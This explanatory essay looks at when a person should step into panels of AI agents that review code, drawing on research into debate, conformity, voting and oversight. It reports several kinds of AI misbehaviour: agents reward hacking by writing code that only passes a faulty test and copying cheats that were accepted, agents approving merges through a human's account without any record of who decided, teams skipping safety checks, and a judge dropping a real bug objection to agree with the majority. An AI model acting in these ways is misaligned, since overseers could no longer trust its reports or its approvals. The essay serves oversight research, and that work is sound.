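# When a human should review the work of AI agents that check one another

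## Where a person can enter a loop of AI agents that check one another

In a verification loop, several AI agents judge a piece of work, exchange their judgements and revise them until they reach a decision. An agent is an AI model that has a role in a task and can produce output and read the output of others. Software companies use groups of agents to check code, and *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI agents for research, describes agents that criticise one another's hypotheses and experimental plans. Agents built on the same model can share its biases whatever their roles, which is one reason the survey gives for also bringing in a human expert. But experts cause delays, cost money and can disagree with one another.

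A person reviewing a single AI system accepts or rejects its output. With a group of agents, the person can step in at several points, and the agents' opinions can change from one point to the next. Early on, the reviewer may find three separate opinions or none yet, while at the end the agents may all agree. The timing can affect how often the final decision is right, how much human time the review takes, and how much anyone can trust the agents' agreement.

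### Three agents and a patch

A developer submits a patch, a small change to a program's code, that alters how an online shop handles customer logins. Three agents, A, B and C, must judge whether the patch is safe to merge into the shop's shared code. Each agent first reads the patch alone and answers "safe" or "unsafe" with a few lines of reasons. A and B answer "safe", but C answers "unsafe" because changing a password would no longer log out other devices, so a thief with a stolen phone would keep access to the account. Next, each agent reads the other two answers and judges the patch again. A and B may see what C found and switch, C may drop the objection, or all three may keep their answers. The agents can repeat this step several times before the system decides by majority vote.

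The agents whose verdicts the vote combines form a panel. They first answer in a blind round, where no agent sees another's answer, and then in discussion rounds. Researchers usually call this procedure multi-agent debate. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), a paper on how such debates fail, describes the general form. In round t = 0, each of n agents answers a question from a starting prompt. In every round t = 1, …, T, each agent receives the question again with the other agents' answers from round t − 1 and writes a new answer. The most common answer in round T becomes the panel's answer.

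*Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026) studies a stricter rule, under which a panel accepts a database query only when every member calls it correct and sends the rest to a human reviewer. Ullah and Serwadda chose this rule because accepting wrong code does more damage than rejecting right code. Under it, C's vote in the blind round alone would stop the patch, which passes two to one under majority rule.

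### Five points of entry

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a person needs in order to reduce the risks of an AI system. One condition is "epistemic access", which is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including which action would reduce the risk. Another is "causal power", the ability to make a relevant change. Both depend heavily on when the person enters the loop, as in the patch example.

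| Point of entry | What the person can see | What the person can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agents start | The patch, its purpose and the agents' instructions | The instructions, the choice of agents, the patch itself |
| After the blind round | Three separate verdicts with reasons, including C's objection | The vote, and what the agents will read in the discussion |
| Between discussion rounds | The current verdicts, and which agents have switched | The remaining rounds and the vote, though the agents have already read one another |
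| After the joint verdict | The final vote and, if the system keeps them, the earlier answers | Whether the merge goes ahead |
| After the decision has taken effect | The patch in use: error reports, complaints, later code that relies on it | Future versions of the code, but no harm already done |

Review is early if the person enters at either of the first two points, before the agents have exchanged answers, and late at any later point.

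Before the agents start, a person mostly works through written instructions. GitHub (2026), which runs a platform for storing and reviewing code, lets a team add a file of standing instructions that its AI reviewer, Copilot, applies. The shop's team could write there that a password change must end every open session, and the agents would see that rule for this patch and all later ones. *ProofAgent Harness* (2026), which presents a system for testing agents, uses the term "Human-on-the-Bridge" for an expert who prepares the tests in advance but does not review individual cases. The weakness of stepping in this early is that the person has to guess which problems will come up.

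A person who enters after the blind round has less to guess, because the two-to-one split marks the patch as doubtful and C's reasons point to the doubtful line. This is also the last point before the agents' answers can influence one another, although similar models may still make the same mistake separately.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype built to let a user step in while a team of agents carries out tasks on the web. The user can edit the plan before anything runs, pause the agents midway, take control of the browser and hand it back, and check the final answer. The agents can also call on the user, but only to clarify something or after other agents have failed, because the designers wanted as few interruptions as possible. The designers had no objective signal for when to interrupt and settled the rule by trying the system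 out. Because these agents divide up a task rather than vote on it, the prototype shows where a person can enter but not what a panel of agents would do at each point.

A natural point for a person to give formal approval is when the agents reach their joint verdict. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a team of agents that searches each proposed change for bugs, filters out false alarms and posts a ranked summary. Approving the change remains "a human call". By contrast, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators have been able since September 2026 to let Copilot's approval count towards the number of approvals a change needs, although the setting is off by default.

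A person's name on an approval is weak evidence that the person took part. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examined code changes at a financial-software startup where Manji is the technical lead. Over two weeks in October 2026, excluding automatic updates, 71 of 263 merges into the main code had no approval except one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. GitHub recorded each one as an ordinary approval by Manji. Manji had made the decision behind some of the approvals that agents submitted this way and had left others to the agents, but nobody recorded which were which. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns more generally that a workflow can include a person who "sees too little, arrives too late", or has no authority to stop it.

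When a decision takes effect depends on the organisation. At Manji's startup, code that reaches the production branch goes live automatically. Manji notes that Anthropic moved its automated testing to between merge and deployment, the step that puts code into use, so a merged patch there must still pass tests. Once the shop's patch is live, the team can undo it within minutes, but it cannot undo what a thief did with the phone in the meantime. For this reason, *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) places the human checkpoint at the irreversible step and leaves routine steps to the agents.

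### What the person does on entering

A person can give the agents criteria or evidence, for instance by asking them to check what happens after a password change or by handing them the output of a test, and leave the verdict to them. A person can also state a verdict, such as "this patch is unsafe", or take over, finish the review alone and perhaps rewrite the patch. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) makes a similar distinction between approving or rejecting an action and adding context or corrections. The distinction is less clear in practice, since a failed test leaves the agents little to decide. But an agent can still compare a test result with the code, whereas it can only follow or resist a verdict that comes without evidence.

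How much a person's verdict counts depends on the rule for using it. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) describes three rules for bringing an outside signal into a panel's vote, and the same arithmetic applies when a person supplies that signal.

- Under substitution, the person's vote replaces one agent's. With A and B for the patch and C against, a human "unsafe" in place of A's vote reverses the result, while in place of C's vote it changes nothing.
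- Under addition, the person casts a fourth vote. The count becomes two against two, and the panel needs a rule for ties.
- Under override, the person replaces the panel's decision outright, whatever the count.

A case is pivotal if replacing one vote could reverse the majority. When an odd number of agents, k, vote and s of them vote "safe", the case is pivotal exactly when |2s − k| = 1. With three agents, that means a two-to-one split. If all three agree, a person cannot change the outcome by replacing one vote or adding another, only by overriding the panel. Overriding means replacing the panel's decision without redoing the work behind it, while taking over includes redoing that work.

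A person can look at the agents' work without telling the agents what they think. Reading the three blind answers and saying nothing leaves the discussion unchanged, while writing "I agree with A" puts a new text in front of every agent. A person can also read only the patch, write down a verdict and withhold it until the agents have voted, so that neither side sways the other. The usual terms for oversight don't capture this difference. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* defines a human "in the loop" as one who approves every consequential action before it runs, a human "on the loop" as one who monitors and steps in on exceptions, and "out of the loop" as the agent acting alone. These terms describe how often a person acts, but not whether the agents have already read one another or whether they hear the person's opinion before forming their own.

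### Accuracy, minutes, delay and reliability

Accuracy, the share of decisions that are right, can mislead on its own. If 90 of 100 patches are safe, a panel that approves everything is 90% accurate. Ullah and Serwadda therefore take the share of correct queries that a panel accepts and subtract the share of wrong queries that it accepts. On this measure, a panel that approves everything scores zero.

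Human minutes per case is the total time people spend divided by all cases, including those that nobody opened. A team that spends twelve minutes on each of 10 patches out of 100 averages 1.2 minutes per case. Small differences add up at current volumes. Anthropic (2026) merged around 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day by September. At the later rate, one human minute per change comes to over 500 hours of work a day. This workload explains the interest in an escalation threshold, which is a level of doubt, risk or disagreement above which a case goes to a person.

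Delay is the time from submission to decision. A two-minute review that waits overnight in a queue takes little attention but delays the decision by a day. If the system pauses its agents until the person answers, the whole wait is added to the task. Records of elapsed time are therefore a poor guide to effort. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026) counts rework as a burden alongside attention and time. Rework takes more minutes and causes more delay later.

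For a late reviewer, the most important measure of a panel's reliability is how often it is wrong while unanimous. This differs from the unanimous agreement rate, which *When Order Matters* (2026) defines for a panel of three as the share of questions on which all the agents give the same answer, right or wrong. Suppose two panels each misjudge 10 patches in 100, so both are 90% accurate. In the first panel, seven of the ten errors come with a split vote, so a person who opens only the split cases has a chance to catch those seven. In the second, all ten errors are unanimous, and the same person catches none.

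### Two worries about timing

An early human opinion may replace the agents' own reasoning. If the developer's manager writes "looks safe to me" before the agents start, C may never look hard at the password change, or may find the fault and play it down. The vote is then three to none, which looks like three separate checks, but two or all three of the agents may only be repeating the manager's opinion. Changing an answer towards the one that others display, whether or not it is right, is called conformity. *Analytic Abduction* (2026), on decisions that people and AI systems make together, describes a related failure called "premature convergence", in which the first participant to reach a confident conclusion pulls the group towards it. A person who gives an opinion before the agents have answered can easily be that participant.

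In a late review, the agents may no longer change their positions. Suppose nobody answers C's objection, but C still switches to "safe" during the discussion. A reviewer who arrives after the vote sees three agents in agreement and no split to follow up. If the reviewer finds the objection in the earlier answers and puts it to the panel again, each agent has by then argued for the patch and read two others doing the same. A reviewer who can override the agents does not need to persuade them, but still has to know which unanimous verdicts to overturn. Other work may also depend on the decision by then. Reichel and colleagues describe an agent that picks a software component and builds further parts and tests around it before any developer looks, so replacing the component means redoing all of them.

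The two worries conflict. An earlier review lets the person influence more, including the independent judgement a panel is meant to provide, while a later one protects that judgement but leaves the person less to influence. Reichel and colleagues see a similar conflict even without a panel, because a developer who steps in too early may not yet know enough to decide well. A person can avoid part of the conflict by reading the blind answers without commenting, or by supplying a test instead of an opinion. How much that helps depends on how easily an agent gives up a right answer, or keeps a wrong one, after reading someone else's.

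## How one agent changes another's answer

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, compared how readily AI models give up right answers with how readily they give up wrong ones. They tested four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from the Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and Llama families. All were small by current standards. Each model first answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions on logic, science and common knowledge on its own. It then read one-line messages from six peers, such as "I choose (C)", and answered again. The researchers wrote these messages themselves so they could control how much the peers agreed.

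In the baseline condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Models that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one in 15.6% of cases. When all six peers agreed on one wrong answer, the figure rose to 62.9%. Models that started with a wrong answer switched to the right one in 32.7% of cases in the baseline and in 51.5% when all six peers were right. Unanimous peers therefore raised switches to a wrong answer by 47.3 percentage points, but switches to the right answer by only 18.8.

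Part of this gap comes from the design. Three of the six baseline peers already backed the right answer, so raising that number to six changed less than cutting it to zero. Qwen2.5-7B is a clear example, since it followed unanimous peers almost every time in both directions, giving up 95.5% of its right answers and correcting 98.2% of its wrong ones. Qu and colleagues add that the gap may also arise because their peers gave no explanations and because the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder. Gemma-2-9B seldom changed its answer in either direction, giving up only 18.4% of its right answers and accepting only 5% of corrections.

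Titles had a smaller effect than agreement. Calling one baseline peer a "team leader" or something similar raised harmful changes from 15.6% to 20.6% and lowered helpful ones from 32.7% to 30.4%. In another test, peers with titles backed one answer and the rest backed another. Going from one titled peer to five made models switch to the titled peers' answer about 30 percentage points more often when it was right and 28 points more often when it was wrong. But the five titled peers also formed a five-to-one majority, so the rise cannot be due to titles alone. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, found that a stated track record influenced three open-weight models more than a title did. A peer described as a professor with a poor record on similar questions had less influence than a peer with no description.

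Qu and colleagues also tried two standard prompts for more careful reasoning. Both made the models less likely to change their answers, but no better at telling good advice from bad. When all the peers agreed on a wrong answer, asking the models to think step by step cut harmful changes from 63.9% to 36.5%, but it also made them less likely to accept a correction. Asking them to reflect before settling on an answer cut harmful changes to 41.2% and helpful ones from 52.7% to 33.4%.

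### Persuaded, going along or reconsidering alone

An agent that changes its answer after reading others might have changed it anyway. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, separated these cases using five copies of GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. The agents answered 4,900 difficult multiple-choice questions in a blind round and disagreed on about a fifth of them. For 1,040 of the disputed questions, the researchers then asked each agent again in three separate ways. One version only invited the agent to reconsider, another showed it the other agents' bare answers, and the last showed it their answers and reasons. This gave 5,200 cases, one for each agent on each question:

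- In 1,923 cases (37%), the agent changed its answer when it reconsidered alone.
- In 960 cases, the agent kept its answer when alone but switched to a peer's after seeing the bare answers. That is 29.3% of the cases that were stable alone, and it is the closest match to going along with the group.
- In 487 cases, the agent switched to a peer's answer only after reading the reasons, which is the closest match to being persuaded.
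- In 1,687 cases the agent never changed, and the remaining 143 fit none of these patterns.

The persuaded agents did not end up right more often. Of their 487 changes, 146 went from wrong to right, 166 from right to wrong and 175 from one wrong answer to another. The agents that went along did slightly better, with 349 corrections against 295 new errors.

The share of answers that a model changes when working alone also varies widely, from 11.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74.1% for Qwen3-Plus on the same kind of question. Counts of changed answers are therefore a poor measure of influence unless they are compared with how often the model changes its answers alone. Even in Qu and colleagues' experiment, models changed 25.3% of their answers when all six peers said only that they were unsure.

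Hao and colleagues' results also limit the claim that models are easier to mislead. Their peers were real agents with real answers, and about half of the agents that were stably wrong had no peer with the right answer. When at least one peer was right, agents that saw bare answers moved from wrong to right 8.75 points more often than from right to wrong, after adjustment for how many peers shared the agent's first answer. The effect of a discussion on an agent's answer therefore depends heavily on which answers its peers give.

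Batra and colleagues tested when an agent settles on a new answer. They ran debates between three copies of the same model and compared them with agents that reconsidered alone for as many rounds. They forced the agent to answer just after it had read the round's messages, before it wrote any reasoning. When Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer during debate, the forced answer already matched the eventual one in 65.4% of cases, against 22.3% when it changed its answer alone. The figures were 52.4% against 35.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and 48.5% against 12.6% for Gemma-4-E4B. Agents in debate therefore often chose their new answer before they wrote their reasons, so a person reading the transcript cannot rely on those reasons to explain the switch.

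The reasoning an agent reads affects its answer. In Qwen3.5-9B, a peer's reasoning with the final answer removed had more than twice the influence of the final answer alone. A plausible explanation also makes a wrong answer more persuasive. Hao and colleagues picked 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead and gave it a wrong answer from one peer. GPT-4o adopted the answer 64.4% of the time when it came alone and 87% of the time when it came with a plausible false explanation. Adding a false explanation also raised the rate from 20% to 37.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23.4% to 54.4% for Qwen3-Plus.

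### Dissent that no longer shows

An agent that gives in to its peers may still carry the information behind its first answer. Ni and Zou (2026) tested this in *Silent Dissent* with questions that need an unstated middle step. For example, to name the capital of the country with the Sagrada Familia, a model has to work out that the country is Spain, which nobody in the conversation mentions. After an agent answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome.

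Ni and Zou then looked inside the model as it began its second answer. A language model processes text in layers, each passing a long list of numbers to the next. A tool called the Jacobian lens turns the numbers at one layer into a ranking of the words the model is inclined to produce. The researchers measured how often "Spain" ranked in the top 100, out of a vocabulary of more than 128,000 entries, and subtracted how often an unrelated country did. A score of 0 means both countries appeared equally often, and 1 means Spain always appeared and the other country never did.

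Ni and Zou ran the test once with the agent's own first answer visible and once with it hidden. The scores below are for agents that gave in.

| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Gave in, first answer hidden | Score, visible | Score, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

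In three of the four models, the premise of the right answer could still be read from the model's internal numbers while the agent gave the wrong answer. This held for all four when the first answer was hidden, so a model can work out the premise again from the question alone. Ni and Zou do not conclude that the agent still believes its first answer. They found that the premise could still affect some models' answers. When they pushed the internal numbers towards the original premise, Qwen3.5-4B returned to its first answer in 41% of cases and Qwen3.6-27B in 19%, compared with 8% and 9% when they pushed towards an unrelated premise. Pushing towards the original premise had no effect in Gemma or Llama.

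Because agents may keep their first view internally, Ni and Zou tested whether counting hidden answers gives better results than counting stated ones. They used open debates between three copies of each model. After one discussion round, the stated votes were right on 71% to 81% of questions, depending on the model, and the hidden votes were no more accurate for any model. For Qwen3.5-4B, the stated vote was right 76% of the time and the hidden vote 71%. Hidden votes were more accurate only in later rounds with Qwen3.6-27B, where the stated answers suddenly became much worse for reasons the researchers could not explain.

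A simpler measure is to keep the blind answers and show them to the reviewer. It is less clear whether the agents should also see their own. Hiding the first answer made Qwen3.5-4B give in on 89% of questions instead of 8%, but it made Llama give in less often.

### What discussion adds to a vote

The best argument for discussion is that one agent may notice something the others missed, as agent C did with the password change. In a vote on the blind answers, the others would outvote C. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested how much of the benefit of multi-agent debate comes from the exchange itself. They had five copies of a model answer questions from seven standard test sets, then compared a vote on the blind answers with several forms of debate. With Qwen2.5-7B, one agent alone averaged 72.1% accuracy, the best form of debate 73.8% and the plain vote 76.9%. With Llama-3.1-8B,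 the figures were 62%, 69.9% and 72.4%.

Voting alone therefore produced the whole gain, and discussion reduced it. For Qwen, though, most of the loss came from one set of arithmetic problems, on which the vote scored 99% and the same form of debate scored 76%. Without that set, the two averages are almost equal, at about 73%. The same form of debate also scored lower with more discussion, falling from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five.

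Choi and colleagues explain the result with a simple model of belief. Suppose an agent spreads a total weight A over the possible answers, with a share p on the right one. It reads n answers from its peers and adds one unit of weight to an option for each peer that chose it. If the peers are on average as likely to be right as the agent is, about np of their answers will be right. The agent's expected share on the right answer is then

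(Ap + np) / (A + n) = p.

Some discussions raise the share of agents with the right answer and others lower it, but on average it doesn't change. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. A majority vote, by contrast, can be more accurate than the individual agents if each is right more than half the time. For example, if three agents are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78.4% of the time.

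The argument holds only if agents count answers without judging them. An agent that can tell a sound objection from a weak one can do better, and in some conditions discussion did beat voting. When Choi and colleagues gave the agents different roles, such as doctor, psychologist and programmer, debate reached 84.2% accuracy on medical questions, compared with 82.4% for voting. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, used logic puzzles in which some characters lie. They found that debate succeeded mainly when the individual models reasoned well and differed from one another, and that pressure from a majority made agents less likely to correct errors.

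Outside knowledge of the correct answers also made discussion much more accurate. In one test, Choi and colleagues fixed an agent's answer as soon as it was right, so that its peers could not change it. This raised accuracy on formal logic after five rounds from 50% to 68.3%, compared with 54% for a plain vote. Systems in real use have no answer key, but a failed software test or a competent reviewer can supply part of the same information.

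Hao and colleagues found that letting agents read one another's reasons made the group's vote no more accurate than having them reconsider alone, even though individual agents improved. Over all 4,900 questions, the vote was right 76.2% of the time on the blind answers, and 77.35% of the time both after agents reconsidered alone and after they read one another's reasons. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the reasons corrected 107 majority decisions and made another 107 wrong, while the whole procedure processed 57% more text.

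For a person who reviews late, the greater problem is what discussion does to the errors that remain. In Batra and colleagues' tests, debate was about one point more accurate than a blind vote in two models, with no clear gain in the third. Compared with reconsidering alone, it also raised the share of questions on which all three agents agreed on a wrong answer, by 3.1 to 7.4 points. The researchers express the loss of independence as a number of effective voters,

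n_eff = 3 / (1 + 2ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the agents in whether they are right. If their errors are independent, ρ is 0 and three agents count as three voters. If they are always right or wrong together, ρ is 1 and they count as one. On questions where the agents had disagreed at first, three debating agents were worth 1.02 to 1.07 voters after twelve rounds, against 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that had reconsidered alone.

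After the agents talked, between 94% and 99% of the groups that had started out divided were unanimous. A reviewer who opens only split votes would miss almost all of these cases, even though the agents disagreed in the blind round. The blind answers are a better basis for choosing which cases to review, even if the agents talk afterward.

### Correcting an error mid-turn

In most debates an agent finishes its message before anyone can reply, so it can build a long argument on a mistake in its first sentence. *Interruptible Multi-Agent Debate* (Kimura, Fukuda and colleagues, 2026) lets the listeners interrupt. The speaker reveals one sentence at a time. After each sentence, the other agents either listen or ask to interrupt, and rate the urgency from 0 to 9. The agent with the most urgent request gets to interrupt, and the system discards the sentences the speaker had not yet revealed.

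Three copies of Llama-3.1-8B discussed 1,000 general-knowledge questions in this way, with a limit of 500 tokens (word fragments) on everything they said aloud. Kimura and colleagues chose the starting answers so that the agents always disagreed. When two of the three agents started out wrong, the final vote was right in 49.5% of debates that allowed interruption, 43.7% of those where the most urgent agent spoke next but nobody could interrupt, and 37.2% of those with a fixed speaking order. When only one started out wrong, the figures were 79.2%, 73.8% and 68.7%. The urgency rule is a fairer comparison than the fixed order, which always let a wrong agent speak first. Allowing interruption raised accuracy by between five and six percentage points over the urgency rule.

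Despite these gains, an immediate vote can still be more accurate than discussion. If two of the three agents are right at the start, an immediate vote is always right, but even the debate with interruptions ended in a wrong answer in about a fifth of those cases. If two agents share the same wrong answer, the vote is always wrong, and the debate reached the right answer in about half of those cases. Let q be the share of two-to-one splits in which the majority is right. A vote is right in a share q of these splits and a debate with interruptions in 0.792q + 0.495(1 − q), so the debate is more accurate only if q is below about 70%. Without interruptions the limit is about 63%, so letting agents interrupt makes discussion worthwhile for more panels.

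In debates with two wrong agents, interruptions improved a listener's answer in 15.2% of cases and worsened it in 7.1%. The timing of interruptions also mattered. When they came between about 50 and 200 tokens, agents with the right answer generally changed a listener's mind more successfully than agents with a wrong one. Between 300 and 350 tokens, the wrong agents did better. The experiment covers one small model and no human listener, but it supports correcting an error before other agents have built on it.

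### Cheating that spreads

Agents copy one another's methods as well as answers. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with programming problems that each contained one faulty test, which correct code always failed. Vaid told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified and forbade them to write code that merely produced the expected output. In most experiments, the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

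When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code, where an automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record held only honest work. In networks of 256 agents without labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

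Rejecting a cheat only partly stopped other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record (34%) cheated themselves. Cheating fell from 96% to 68% when agents saw a note that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance and penalised the cheater. One likely reason agents kept cheating is that the record still showed a method that worked, when no honest solution could pass. Vaid did not test whether deleting the rejected code would stop the spread.

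Early warnings worked much better. When an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, but 82% did if it was already marked as accepted. A reviewer who finds a cheat after acceptance therefore has to correct more than that one submission. The cheating also carried over to a new problem in the same conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, against 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%, so replacing the agents may remove much of the effect.

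Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task had the same kind of fault. The results also depended heavily on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

### Checks that nobody makes

Agents can also affect one another just by sharing the work. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked single agents and teams to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Anthropic model.

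With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for a single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but at most about five for the two other models. Teams ran the finished program on real data less often, found fewer of its dangerous errors and were less likely to fix those they found. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from studies of bystanders who fail to help in an emergency because others are present. Differences in how often agents tested the programs and found and fixed errors accounted for 84% of the average gap. Teams also did worse on a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, but the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, which was not statistically significant.

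More contact between the agents helped only sometimes. Group chats helped some models on the sepsis task, but having agents review one another's parts did not close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The most dependable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one programmer responsible for the whole program and authorized to change any part of it. On the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by 32 percentage points over an ordinary team, compared with 24 points for a single agent. The manager wrote the specification before dividing up the work. A person who steps in before the agents start could require both measures in the instructions.

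## What review can change before and after a panel's discussion

Panels tend to agree after discussion, and a reviewer with one vote cannot reverse a unanimous panel. Shu measured how quickly a panel reaches agreement and how much an outside check could change before and after that point. The experiment used a small set of software tests in place of a human reviewer.

### Seven judges and 600 programs

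Shu collected 600 short programs that AI models had written for standard coding exercises. Seven other models, from seven companies, judged whether each program was correct, first in a blind round and then in three discussion rounds. In discussion, each judge saw the other six judges' latest verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning from each. Shu hid the judges' names and shuffled their order so that no judge could favour a particular peer. Shu determined which programs were correct by running each one against a full set of tests, and did not show the judges the results.

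In the blind round, the judges were unanimous on 25% of the programs and split 4–3 on 98 of them. The majority was right 82.2% of the time overall, but only 65.3% when the vote was 4–3.

Shu then discarded a program as soon as any judge gave an answer with no readable verdict. This removed 277 programs in the first discussion round and left 291 after the third. One judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, contributed to 256 of the 277 removals. Hard programs were removed most often, including 86 of the 98 with a 4–3 vote in that first round. The figures below therefore describe mostly easy programs, and the experiment cannot show how discussion would have affected most of the close votes.

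| Round | Unanimous votes | 4–3 votes | Verdicts changed since the last round | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 39.5% | 10 | – | 91.8% |
| First discussion | 95.2% | 2 | 11.8% | 92.4% |
| Second discussion | 98.6% | 0 | 0.7% | 92.4% |
| Third discussion | 99.3% | 0 | 0.1% | 92.4% |

About 93% of the total rise in unanimity came in the first discussion round. Without Doubao's votes, unanimity still rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in that round, so the jump does not depend on one unreliable judge. But the six-judge panel covered only 298 programs, so most of the hard ones were still missing. In a smaller test on 141 mathematics problems, unanimity similarly rose from 73.8% to 97.2% after one round.

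Discussion hardly changed the panel's accuracy, but it eliminated dissent on the programs the majority got wrong. In the blind round, the majority was wrong on 24 programs, and eight of those votes were unanimous. Three rounds of discussion corrected two of those majorities and made no correct majority wrong. The majority was still wrong on the other 22 programs, and all 22 votes were unanimous.

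A reviewer who opened only split votes could have caught 16 errors before the discussion and none afterwards. Still, a split was a weak sign of error among these 291 programs. The 176 split votes contained 16 errors (9%), while the 115 unanimous votes contained eight (7%). The size of the split was more useful. Across all 600 programs, 4–3 votes accounted for 16% of the cases and about a third of the errors.

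Panels can also be unanimously wrong without any discussion, because similar models make similar mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that all nine judges on a panel were wrong at the same time on 5.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one item in the whole test. Kohli estimated that the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent voters. A reviewer who relies on disagreement to find errors will miss these even before the panel's discussion.

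### When one vote can reverse a majority

A reviewer's vote that replaces one judge's can reverse the majority only in a pivotal case, where the margin is 1. If s of the k judges vote "correct" and k is odd, the margin is m = |2s − k|, which is 1 for a 4–3 vote, 3 for 5–2 and 7 for 7–0.

The majority verdict is "correct" when 2s − k is positive and "incorrect" when it is negative. Because k is odd, 2s − k is never zero. Replacing one vote changes s by at most 1, so it changes 2s − k by at most 2. An odd number can change sign in a step of 2 only by going from 1 to −1 or from −1 to 1, so replacing one vote can change the verdict only if the margin was 1. Conversely, when the margin is 1, reversing one majority vote always reverses the verdict.

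- A 4–3 vote becomes 3–4 if the new vote replaces one of the four and disagrees with them. Replacing one of the three can only leave the majority as it is or enlarge it.
- A 5–2 vote becomes 4–3 at worst, with the same majority.
- A 7–0 vote becomes 6–1 at worst. Reversing it would take four replacements.

This holds however good the new vote is. A perfect expert and a coin toss have the same effect on a 7–0 vote, which is none. Shu puts the expected change in accuracy, ΔA, as

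ΔA = P(m = 1) × [P(fix | m = 1) − P(break | m = 1)].

P(m = 1) is the share of pivotal items. P(fix | m = 1) is the probability that the replacement corrects a wrong majority on such an item, and P(break | m = 1) is the probability that it overturns a right one. Discussion affects the first factor, and the reviewer's quality affects the other two.

For the outside vote, Shu used a fixed fifth of the tests. If a program passed them, the vote was "correct". Shu put this vote in the place of each of the seven judges in turn, on all 291 programs, which makes 2,037 substitutions per round. On the blind votes, eight of them changed the panel's decision, and all eight were corrections. They came from only two programs, each of which had four majority votes whose replacement reversed the result. Since ten programs were pivotal, 70 of the substitutions had a chance to matter, and the formula gives

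ΔA = 10/291 × (8/70 − 0) ≈ 0.0039,

or 0.39 percentage points. After each of the three discussion rounds, the same substitutions changed nothing. Two programs still had a 4–3 vote after the first discussion round, but the test result agreed with the majority on both. From the second round on there was no pivotal program left, so no single vote from any source could have changed a decision.

The early gain was small and could not have been large. If the majority had been wrong on all ten pivotal programs and the outside vote always right, replacing a judge at random would have raised accuracy by two points. Close votes were more common among the full 600 programs, where the substitution raised accuracy on those votes by 5.8 points, or about one point overall, but the margin of error included zero. The contrast between eight changes and none rests on two programs. The arithmetic behind that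 contrast is certain, but the practical value of checking early depends on how many close votes a panel produces.

### A second look, bare labels and reasons

The judges' agreement would be useful to a reviewer if they had persuaded one another with good arguments. To test whether they had, Shu reran the first discussion round from the same blind answers, with parts of the discussion removed. In one version, Shu asked the judges to take a second careful look without showing them anything from their peers. In another, the judges saw their peers' real verdicts without any reasons. In a third, they saw verdicts drawn at random, with stock sentences as reasons. The table covers the 280 programs with readable verdicts in every version.

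| What the judges saw before answering again | Unanimous votes | Share of the full rise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (blind round) | 43.2% | – |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% | 69% |
| No peers, only a request to look again | 83.6% | 79.6% |
| Real verdicts without reasons | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| Real verdicts with reasons | 93.9% | 100% |

Most of the agreement formed without anyone presenting an argument. Adding the reasons to the real verdicts raised unanimity by only 4.3 points, with an uncertainty range of 0.7 to 8.1. The judges changed a similar share of verdicts in every version, between 10.4% and 11.8%. So when a judge joins the majority after a discussion, the discussion may have had little effect on that decision.

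In one case Shu describes, a judge found a real bug but dropped its objection because "the majority of reviewers" had called the program correct. The judge gave no reason concerning the code.

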